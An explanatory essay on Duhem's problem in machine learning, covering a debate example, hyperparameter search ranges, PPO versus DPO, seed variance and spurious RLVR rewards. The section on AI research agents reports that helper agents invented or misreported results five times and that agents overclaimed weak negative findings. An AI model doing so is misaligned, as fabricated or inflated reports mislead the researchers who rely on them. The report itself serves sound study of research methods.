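# Duhem–Quine underdetermination: what to blame when a machine learning method fails

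## Why a failed experiment does not say which assumption was wrong

Scientists can rarely derive a prediction from one idea alone. They also rely on assumptions about their instruments, their materials and the surrounding conditions, so a failed prediction does not by itself show which of these claims was false. Philosophers of science call this problem Duhem–Quine underdetermination, after Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science who set it out in 1906, and Willard Van Orman Quine, an American philosopher who widened it in 1951. "Underdetermination" means that the evidence leaves open which of several claims is true or false. The narrower question of which assumption to blame after a failure is called Duhem's problem.

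Machine learning researchers face Duhem's problem whenever a new technique works less well than they hoped. The problem matters in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because researchers there use these results to decide which lines of work to drop.

### A debate experiment that fails

An invented example shows how much a single prediction can depend on. In AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems, two copies of a language model argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. A team wants to test the core idea that debate helps a weak judge reach true answers. The judge is a small language model, and the questions are about long stories that only the debaters can read. The judge answers 400 questions after reading a debate and another 400 after reading advice from a single model. The team predicts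 that debate will raise the judge's accuracy by about five percentage points, but the judge scores 61% with debate and 62% with the single adviser.

To get from the core idea to the predicted gain, the team needed further claims, its auxiliary assumptions:

- The code showed the judge the whole transcript, with each speech under the right speaker.
- The settings for training the debaters, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes a model), let them learn to argue well.
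- The debating model was capable enough to find the decisive passage and expose a false claim about it.
- The judge was strong enough to follow the argument and weak enough to need it.
- The debates used in training resembled those in the test.
- Argument could settle the questions, and the answer key was right.
- The single adviser was a fair baseline, that is, a fair method to compare debate against.
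- Accuracy was the right measure, and 400 questions on each side were enough to reveal a gain of five points.

Any of these assumptions could be false even if debate works as well as its proponents hope. The list is also certainly incomplete, since it includes only the assumptions someone thought to write down.

### The logic of the conjunction

Write H for the core idea, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and E for the predicted result. The test then has this form:

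(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies E.
E did not occur.
Therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

The inference is valid, but it does not identify which claim is false. The core idea and the eight auxiliaries above make nine claims, which can be marked true or false in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The failure rules out only the combination in which all nine are true. Of the 511 that remain, 255 keep the core idea. These counts show how little deduction rules out, but they are not probabilities, and they give no reason to think the remaining combinations equally likely.

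Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, compares this with the simpler case in which a hypothesis directly implies an observation. Under Kepler's first law, planets move in ellipses, so enough observed positions off the ellipse refute it. Newton's laws of motion and gravity imply nothing about the solar system until an astronomer adds auxiliary assumptions, such as how many planets there are and that only gravity acts on them. In the 1840s, Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated this way. Adams and Leverrier blamed the assumed number of planets and worked out where an eighth would have to be. In 1846, observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. Leverrier then tried to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, but no one found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's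 theory, later accounted for the drift. The two anomalies had looked alike, and both failures had the same logical form, but the fault lay in an auxiliary assumption for Uranus and in the main theory for Mercury.

### Duhem's argument

*Physical Theory and Experiment*, an extract from Duhem's book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906, English translation 1954), begins by contrasting physics with physiology. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root can set theory aside and report whether the limb still moves. A physicist needs theory to adjust instruments and interpret readings, so anyone who reports a result in physics is trusting a whole group of theories.

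Duhem's main example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a ray of polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener deduced that, if so, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands parallel to the surface. He ran the experiment, found no such bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. Duhem pointed out that Wiener had also assumed that light consists of periodic vibrations at right angles to the ray, that their mean kinetic energy measures the intensity of the light, and that the darkening of a photographic plate indicates this intensity. Henri Poincaré had shown that one can keep Neumann's assumption by giving up the assumption about kinetic energy and measuring intensity by mean potential energy instead. A debate researcher who responds to a failed experiment by saying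 that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure is likewise keeping the hypothesis and changing the measure.

Duhem also argued that a crucial experiment, which is supposed to settle which of two rival theories is true, cannot do so in physics. Newton's theory that light consists of projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light travels slower in water. In Duhem's view, this showed that Newton's system of optics was wrong somewhere, but not whether the error was in the projectile hypothesis or in an assumption about how matter acts on the projectiles. Even refuting the projectile hypothesis would not have proved the wave theory, because no one can list every possible theory of light, and Maxwell later proposed another.

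Duhem compared a physicist whose theory has failed to a doctor, who has to infer the source of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel. He left the choice of what to blame to "good sense", a judgement that logic does not dictate but that reasonable people come to share, so he did not think the choice was arbitrary. Biot had defended the projectile theory for years with one correction after another, but he gave it up after Foucault's result. Logic did not force him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have been unreasonable.

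Good sense is the weak part of Duhem's account. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2018) objects that he gave no criteria for telling who has it, and that both sides of a dispute will claim it. The paper's own proposal is more useful. It accepts that the problem has no solution in its purely logical form, which treats H and every auxiliary alike. But scientists almost always know something more about the assumptions, such as which have passed earlier tests, and this can justify suspecting one before another. Probabilities are one way to express this knowledge, and a later section uses them to divide the blame.

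Dietrich and Honenberger also retell a case from early genetics in which nobody had listed the false assumption. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot crossed yellow mice that each carried one factor for yellow coats and one for another colour. Mendel's theory predicted three yellow offspring for every one of another colour. Cuénot got about 2.55 to 1, and could not breed any mouse with two yellow factors. He supposed that sperm and egg did not combine at random, while Thomas Hunt Morgan denied that germ cells are pure. Castle and Little proposed instead that embryos with two yellow factors die, and the smaller litters in Cuénot's crosses supported their explanation. Mendel's prediction had depended on the unstated assumption that all combinations survive equally well. Likewise, a fault in an evaluation script appears in no one's statement of what the experiment assumed until someone finds it.

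### Quine's wider claim and two objections

Duhem limited his thesis to physics and to groups of hypotheses of moderate size. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, removed both limits. He described all of human knowledge, from geography to mathematics, as one fabric that touches experience only at its edges. A conflict with experience forces some change in the fabric, but there are many places to make it. He argued that anyone can therefore hold any statement true "come what may" by changing enough of the others. A person determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street can dismiss contrary evidence as hallucination or, in the extreme, revise the laws of logic. For the same reason, no statement is safe from revision. Quine did not recommend such manoeuvres. He thought people prefer revisions that are simple and change little else, and he regarded these preferences as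 pragmatic.

For machine learning, it is enough to accept the narrower claim that an experiment tests a group of assumptions, rather than all of our knowledge. Gillies remarks that Adams and Leverrier used many hypotheses to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but none about how bees make honey. A debate experiment likewise tests a few dozen claims about models, data and code together. If it failed, no one involved would consider rejecting arithmetic to defend debate as a method.

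The term "underdetermination" is often used for two related problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses "holist" underdetermination for Duhem's problem, in which any of several assumptions could be to blame for a failed experiment. It separates this from the "contrastive" kind, in which several rival theories fit the same evidence equally well. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has a version of the contrastive problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that several distinct features inside a model can each appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to pick out the true cause.

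Grünbaum (1959), in *The Duhemian Argument*, disputed the idea that a hypothesis H can always be rescued. Suppose the experiment yields an unexpected result O. To keep H as part of the explanation, its defender needs revised auxiliaries R such that H and R together imply O. Logic does not guarantee that a nontrivial R exists, and Grünbaum concluded that the defender must produce one in each case. In the debate example, "debate happens to lower this judge's score by one point" is trivial because it only restates the result. "This judge loses track of arguments longer than a page" is nontrivial because it would explain why debate brought no gain and also implies that shorter debates should help the same judge, which the team can check.

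Grünbaum may not have been refuting Duhem. Ariew's *The Duhem Thesis* counts the claim Grünbaum attacked among those that critics attribute to Duhem but that fit Quine better. This seems mostly right, since Duhem's central point was only that a failed experiment does not show which assumption is wrong. But Duhem also wrote, without proof, that physicists would "undoubtedly" have managed to build a projectile optics that agreed with Foucault's experiment if they had cared to try. Either way, Grünbaum's objection rightly leaves it to whoever blames an auxiliary assumption to show which one was false, because "some auxiliary may have been false" is true after every failure and so cannot explain any particular one.

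In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), Laudan accepted most of the logic but denied that much follows from it. He argued that writers on underdetermination confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. He distinguished two ways to reconcile a theory with a result that counts against it. The first is to make them compatible by deleting whichever auxiliary assumption linked them. This always works, but the deleted assumption usually supported other explanations, which are lost with it. If the debate team stops assuming that judges follow the transcripts, the failure no longer counts against the core idea, but the idea also loses the support of any earlier success that depended on that assumption. The second is to find new auxiliaries that imply the result, though Grünbaum showed that nobody can count on finding them. Even a defender who does must still show that the revised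 set of claims has as much support as a rival set that drops the theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that the rules of good reasoning Laudan appeals to are also beliefs, and so are open to revision like any others. This has some force as a point about knowledge in general. It has little force in a dispute over a machine learning result, where both sides already accept the same statistics and the same standards for a fair comparison, and disagree about whether the judge was too weak. Neither objection refutes Duhem's logical point, but they do show that being able to keep the core idea doesn't make keeping it as reasonable as giving it up.

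### How machine learning differs from Duhem's physics

Wiener's bands either appeared or did not, but the debate team predicted a difference between two averages, which vary by chance. Suppose debate really does raise the judge's accuracy from 62% to 67%, and every other assumption is true. With 400 questions on each side, debate would still come out at least a point behind about one time in 25, because of which questions happened to be drawn. If the true gain is three points, this happens about one time in eight. The assumptions therefore make E probable rather than implying it, so the experiment can fail even when all of them are true.

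In this weaker version, the blame still falls on the whole set of assumptions. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse Lucia de B* makes this point about a court case in which a statistician calculated how improbable certain events were if only chance was at work. An improbable outcome casts doubt on the hypothesis of interest only if the auxiliary hypotheses in the calculation are realistic. If they aren't, the outcome may equally be evidence against them. The sensitivity of the test also matters. Ferenc Huszár, quoted in *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics*, compared getting a deep learning method to work on a dataset to a statistical test with very low power, meaning one that is unlikely to detect a real effect. He was complaining about reported successes, which researchers reach by tweaking settings and publishing the best of several attempts.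 Low power is at least as much of a problem for failures, because a test that often misses real effects will often fail when the idea is right.

The auxiliary assumptions in machine learning also differ in kind from Duhem's, many of which were laws of nature. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) describes a machine learning experiment as consisting of code, supporting software, training and test data, and settings that include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the random seeds that fix the experiment's chance elements. Most of these are choices, and a choice such as a learning rate of 0.001 is neither true nor false. The auxiliary assumption is that the choice was adequate, meaning that the effect will show up at that setting if the core idea is right.

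A researcher can easily change one choice in a machine learning experiment, such as the judge, keep everything else the same and run it again. To that extent, the researcher is more like a watchmaker, who can inspect each part separately, than a doctor, who has to diagnose the whole patient. But the parts interact, so a learning rate that suits one model may ruin another. It is also hard to refute a claim about a method when, as is often the case, it means only that *some* reasonable choice of settings makes the method work. Ten failures at ten settings do not contradict that claim, because there is always an eleventh to try. A core idea becomes testable only once its defenders say which settings should have been good enough.

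Physicists also test more of their assumptions beforehand. According to *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs particle, they kept theoretical assumptions to a minimum. They had tested some of the auxiliaries extensively before the collider was built, and could test others in place because its experiments overlap. The debate team may have picked its judge and questions for this one experiment, with no record of how either behaves elsewhere. Checking has limits in any field. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024), which applies Duhem and Quine to neural networks, argues that no one can fully test the assumptions behind an error estimate in a way that holds for the future. The difference between the two fields is one of degree, but it is large, so a failure in machine learning usually leaves more assumptions that could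 be to blame.

The core idea can also be either a claim of truth or a claim of usefulness, and people who argue about failed methods often have different kinds in mind. One claim of truth is that language models represent concepts linearly, so that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite those activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Its advocates may make a claim of usefulness, for example that it detects harmful requests better than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations with labelled examples. Even if concepts were perfectly linear, the autoencoder could lose to the probe, because only the probe learns from labels. Losing the comparison therefore refutes the claim of usefulness for that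 task, but may be only weak evidence against the claim that concepts are linear.

Claims of truth and claims of usefulness also allow different excuses. If a tool works only after its inventor has spent a month adjusting it, the need for that work is a good defence of the underlying theory but a poor defence of the tool, since users would have to do the work too. Debate involves both kinds of claim. The claim of truth is that a liar finds it harder than an honest speaker to survive cross-examination, and the claim of usefulness is that a judge is more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, given the same resources. The invented experiment tested only the claim of usefulness at all directly.

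### Run, method and agenda

A failure can count against three things that differ greatly in scope. The *run* is a single execution of an experiment, with its code, seed, settings, models and data. The *method* is a specific technique, such as a debate in which each side gives two speeches and a model judges. The *agenda* is a line of research, such as research on debate, whose many methods rest on a shared core idea.

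The debate team observed one failed run. To conclude that the method does not work, the team must also assume that the settings were adequate and the outcome was not a fluke. To conclude that the agenda is in trouble, it must further assume either that this method fairly represents what the agenda can offer or that it failed because of something all debate methods share. More runs can support the first set of assumptions, but not the second. A hundred careful repetitions with the same unsuitable judge would reliably show only that debate fails with that judge.

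A negative result can count against a method's design without counting against the idea behind it. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024), a position paper, cites 1994 work by Bengio and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The training signal in these networks fades as it travels back through many steps, so they struggle to learn connections between distant parts of a sequence. This result identified a specific fault in the standard method. Researchers kept the idea of recurrence and changed the design, most successfully in the long short-term memory network, which carries information across many steps along a protected path. If the 1994 paper had reported only poor scores, readers could not have known whether to repair recurrent networks or abandon them. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) argues more generally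 that a valuable negative result establishes where the failure occurs, whether it recurs across methods and datasets, and which assumptions are responsible.

When a method fails, defenders of the agenda behind it usually answer that some other method might succeed. Jeff Bowers, a psychologist who disputes claims that current neural networks resemble the brain, says he hears this whenever he shows that a set of models fails. He agrees that some neural network must succeed, since the brain is one. But the researchers he criticises based their claims on the particular models that failed, so those claims are still wrong even if a future model succeeds. Similarly, if a laboratory announces that its debate protocol makes a weak judge reliable, and the protocol then fails under the conditions the laboratory named, the announcement was wrong even if a better protocol appears the following year. A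 later section discusses the philosopher Imre Lakatos's test for whether an agenda can keep giving this answer indefinitely.

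## Failures caused by tuning, random variation or code

A failed run is evidence against a method only if the method was tested fairly. Researchers may have tuned it less thoroughly than the rival method, random variation may have lowered its score, or their code may have left out a detail the method needs. These problems rarely stop the program or produce an error message. Training finishes, and the evaluation returns a lower score than the method would get in a fair test.

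### How the search range can decide the winner

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, but researchers have to choose the hyperparameters beforehand. They usually pick a range of values for each one, train models with many values from those ranges and report the best result. Papers often don't explain why they used those ranges. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of range can determine which of two methods performs better.

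They began with a well-known comparison of optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. Each optimiser was used to train VGG16, an image-classification network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient to find the direction of change that reduces the error, and scales the step by one learning rate for all weights. The heavy-ball method adds momentum from earlier steps. Adam is an adaptive optimiser, meaning it also scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients.

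The original search tried learning rates spaced by factors of two and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Cooper and colleagues repeated it, SGD and heavy ball reached higher test accuracy than Adam. When they searched again and also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's formula, all the optimisers performed about equally well. Either search alone would support a firm conclusion, but the two conclusions contradict each other. Confidence intervals did not reveal this conflict because they reflect variation within one search, not the effect of searching different settings.

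Adam divides a running average of the gradients by √v + ε, where v is a running average of their squares. In a later round of the experiment, Adam did best with ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². √v is negligible compared with an ε that large, so every weight gets practically the same scaling and Adam behaves almost exactly like an optimiser with plain momentum. This seems to be largely why it caught up with the non-adaptive methods. The result supports the claim that Adam can match SGD on this task, but not the idea that adapting the step for each weight helps.

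### A defence within a stated search budget

To make the problem precise, Cooper and colleagues imagined a demon that wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can run searches with any ranges and random seeds it likes, and can delete records before handing over the rest. It stands for bad luck and arbitrary choices more than for fraud. Let p be the claim that SGD outperforms Adam, and let Bp mean that the researcher concludes p from the records. For any statement q, ◊ₜq means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to make q true and takes an average time of at most t. A way of drawing conclusions is safe within budget t if, for every claim p,

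¬(◊ₜBp ∧ ◊ₜB¬p).

If the demon can lead the researcher to conclude p, it must not also be able to lead the researcher to conclude not-p. The image-classification example breaks this rule because one search range leads to p and another to not-p.

The remedy is a more sceptical researcher, whose conclusions B* follow the rule

B*p = Bp ∧ ¬◊ₜB¬p.

This researcher accepts p only if the records support p and no demon with budget t could have produced records supporting not-p. The demon therefore cannot bring about both B*p and B*¬p. B*p requires that the demon be unable to lead the ordinary researcher to not-p within the budget, while B*¬p requires that the demon be able to do so.

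Nobody can check every strategy a demon might use, so the paper also gives a practical version for random search, which draws settings at random from a chosen distribution. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The guarantee holds if R is at least √(t·e^(γK)/K), where t is the demon's budget and γ limits how far any two permitted search distributions may differ. Because R grows only with the square root of t, a researcher can withstand a demon with a much larger budget. But R grows exponentially with γK, so the guarantee requires many more trials if reasonable people would search very different ranges.

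Cooper and colleagues tried a looser version on the image task, with 200 runs of each optimiser. They drew 10,000 random subsamples, and 78.8% of them supported the claim that SGD does not beat Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would accept that claim, but would draw no conclusion if the threshold were 80%.

The defence guarantees consistent conclusions, but they can still be false because the best settings may lie outside all the permitted ranges. It still improves the report of a failure by changing "the method does not work" to "the method does not work for anyone who searches these ranges with this budget". A critic can then name the range that the search should have included. A later section deals with critics who say only that some untried setting would work. The choice of range matters for any method with an influential setting, such as the one that controls how many features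 a sparse autoencoder may use at once.

*The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (Forde and Paganini, 2019) recommends borrowing a method from particle physics and writing a modified model's performance as the baseline plus μ times the expected improvement. The optimiser, starting weights and hyperparameters are then "nuisance parameters", which affect the measurement without being its subject. If researchers know little about their effects, a wide range of values of μ will fit the data, including zero, which would mean no improvement. Forde and Paganini used this argument to cast doubt on published improvements, but the same range may also include a worthwhile gain.

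### PPO and DPO

Implementation details also changed the standing of a central technique in alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model learns to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older approach, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to make the language model produce answers that score well. PPO tries to maximise the average of

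r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a reference model, normally the SFT model. The second term penalises the model for drifting from the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. The best possible model under the formula above implies a reward for every answer, up to a term that cancels when two answers share a prompt. DPO therefore trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

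−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In effect, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It is simpler and cheaper to run, because the model does not have to generate answers during training.

In early 2024 the evidence on DPO and PPO conflicted. DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks, but ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that academic versions of PPO lacked important details. They took a PPO implementation with a batch size of 64 and made three changes, one after another. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the training signal so that its size stays comparable from batch to batch. This signal measures how much better an answer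 did than expected. The second, a larger batch, bases each update on more answers. The third, a moving-average reference, makes the reference model slowly follow the model in training instead of staying fixed.

The table gives the share of programming problems in the APPS benchmark that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved within five attempts. Iterative DPO trains on answers the model generates.

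| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

A team that tested only plain PPO would have seen it lose to iterative DPO by 16 points on the introductory problems. With all three changes, PPO won by 10 points, though the core idea of training against a reward was the same. The changes mattered much less for dialogue, where they raised PPO's score on a separate reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718. Plain PPO already beat DPO there, which scored 0.611.

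DPO failed much worse on CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO solved 22.4%, while DPO solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. If PPO's fall below its starting model was a sign of a bad run, DPO's collapse could be one too. Xu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to blame the method. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the data contain only a preference for the first over the second. PPO's penalty rules out the third answer, so PPO settles on the first. But DPO's loss is just as low if the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9, because the loss depends only on the two answers in the data. This example shows that DPO can fail in a way that PPO cannot, but not that DPO failed this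 way on CodeContest.

Later comparisons found a smaller gap. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also from 2024, compares both methods on the same data and base models. PPO was ahead by an average of 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, that study found an improvement of 8% from better preference data and only 2.5% from replacing DPO with PPO.

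Researchers have also found faults in DPO that tuning is unlikely to explain. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes an example with only three answers, so small that a poor learning rate probably isn't to blame. DPO ranked the answers in the wrong order when one pair had 50 comparisons and the other two pairs had five each, but it improved the average reward when every pair had ten.

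Despite this, DPO stayed in use. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes it as the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment because of its simplicity and efficiency. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO's formula under identical conditions, and none outperformed the original. The comparison used 100 runs and a strict correction for testing many variants at once, which makes false successes unlikely. But with about five runs per variant, it could easily have missed small gains.

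Much of PPO's poor academic record therefore came from how people had run it, at least on programming tasks. Its defenders were right that the reward-based idea had not been tested fairly. The case for using PPO is still mixed, though. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that PPO takes four to eight times the training resources of the alternative, and recommends it mainly when the preference data cover too little or the model needs to explore beyond them.

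### Random variation

Even with good settings, repeating an experiment rarely gives the same score. A language model usually picks each next word at random according to probabilities it computes, so its score depends on the random seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on nine models that solve mathematics problems, using 20 seeds for each. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40. One more correct answer on AIME'24 adds 3.3 points.

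Evaluation settings had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely words, moved it by up to 8. One model's score on AIME'24 differed by as much as 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation package and 17.7% with another, but each figure came from only three seeds, so part of the gap may be chance.

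Hochlehnert and colleagues were mainly concerned with false successes. For example, they re-evaluated the OpenRS models with repeated seeds and found no significant improvement over their base model, despite reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Figures from the re-evaluation show that the same random variation can easily hide a real gain.

The developers of DeepScaleR took R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gave it further reinforcement learning. Over ten seeds on AIME'24, R1-Distill averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6. It also did better on other benchmarks, so the gain is probably real. Suppose that these figures are exact and that scores roughly follow a normal distribution. A team that runs each model once will see a difference that averages 8.3 points,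 with a standard deviation of

√(4.8² + 6.6²) ≈ 8.2 points.

The difference will be zero or negative about 15% of the time, and a team that got such a result would conclude that the extra training had not helped. With ten seeds per model, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 8.2/√10, or about 2.6 points, and the chance of a zero or negative difference drops below one in a thousand.

Detecting a smaller gain takes far more runs. With the same spread, a true gain of three points would disappear or reverse in more than a third of single-run comparisons. The team would need nearly 60 seeds per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for small benchmarks, which is enough for DeepScaleR's gain but not for one of three points. These seeds affect only how a finished model samples its answers. Training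 the model again could add further variation, and using more seeds would not remove the variation due to which 30 problems the benchmark contains.

### Code, and experiments run by AI agents

Omissions in code are hard to notice. PPO without advantage normalisation, for example, is still a valid implementation and runs, so a researcher can detect the omission only by comparing the results with those of a better implementation or with the starting model.

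Such faults are harder to find when AI agents write and run the code, because there may be no person who knows it in detail. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for computing hardware. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except one fault in the software that controlled them. The reviewers still rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

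One research question was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables has learned from. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Most of its tests used artificial shifts in the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector based on the model's internals could have an advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". An automated reviewer had made much the same objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that such an advantage is absent in general. The agents tended to respond to such criticism by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

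*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* divides an experiment into separate steps of design, implementation, execution, analysis and interpretation. The agents in these projects implemented and ran experiments well. They failed mostly at design, by choosing tests that were too weak, and at interpretation, by concluding too much from the results. A negative result from such an agent is decent evidence that the particular things it tried scored badly, but much weaker evidence against the idea. To judge how much the result counts against the idea, a reader needs to know how many alternatives the agent tried, on what data, and how soon it gave up. The length of the project is a poor guide, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

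The agents also made plain errors. In the table-data project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the negative finding until the agent found a mistake in the statistics. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case before the final draft. These are only the errors that someone found. The agent found the statistical mistake after it had contradicted the paper's conclusion, and would have had less reason to look for a mistake that lowered the detector's score, because that result would have fitted the conclusion.

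Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model used up its model budget in just over two days and again produced a negative result from weak tests, although it found a dataset with a real shift. Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written the papers. Stronger models may do better. But both models made the same kind of error on this question, so the software that controlled the first agent probably didn't cause it.

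### Telling a badly run test from a fair one

The clearest warning of a fault is a method that leaves a model worse than it started. PPO's drop from 38.6% to 18.0% on introductory problems should have prompted a search for faults before anyone drew a conclusion about reinforcement learning. A good way to look for them is to run the same code on a task where the method is known to work. If the code matches the published result there and fails only on the new task, a coding error becomes less likely.

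If the best value found in a hyperparameter search lies at the edge of the range, better ones may lie beyond it. Cooper and colleagues kept moving their range for ε until Adam's accuracy began to fall, which is good evidence that they had gone far enough. Both methods also need comparable tuning effort. Giving them an equal number of trials may not achieve this, because Adam has more settings than SGD and the trials explore them less thoroughly.

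A fair test must also be able to detect the gain that the team predicted. Before running the main comparison, the team can use the variation between seeds to work out how large a gain must be to be detectable. It can also check the whole setup with a case that ought to succeed. In the invented debate experiment, the team could show the judge the decisive passage of each story along with the correct argument. If the judge's accuracy still did not rise, the fault would lie in the judge, the code or the answer key, and the failed comparison would not be evidence against debate.

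## Failures caused by the base model, its scale or the training data

A method can fail because of the base model even when the code, the settings and the number of runs are adequate. Most training methods start from a base model, which has already learned from a large body of text during pretraining, and they often work by strengthening something the model learned there. The same method may therefore succeed on a base model that learned it and fail on one that did not. This means the claim that a method works depends on an auxiliary assumption about the base model, and researchers who use only one model never test that assumption.

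### Random rewards that raised maths scores

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of the model's answers during training and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the natural explanation for RLVR's success, that the model learns from the rewards which answers are right, by using rewards that carry little or no such information. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's maths model with seven billion parameters. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. They trained it with five different rewards and kept everything else the same.

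| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on nine other models. The smaller Qwen maths model also improved, though more slowly with random rewards. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat with random, wrong-answer and format rewards, and made significant gains only with correct ones. Meta's Llama models gained little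 from the uninformative rewards or got worse.

The same division appeared in retests of two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single labelled example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others. One team could have reported that either method failed on Llama while another reported that it succeeded on Qwen, without either team making a mistake.

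Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in a behavior learned during pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it cannot run the code and instead predicts the output. Before the extra training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with the random, wrong-answer or format reward, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

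To test whether the code mattered, they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also tried rewarding only answers without Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the explanation predicts. But the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500, so the code habit cannot be the whole explanation.

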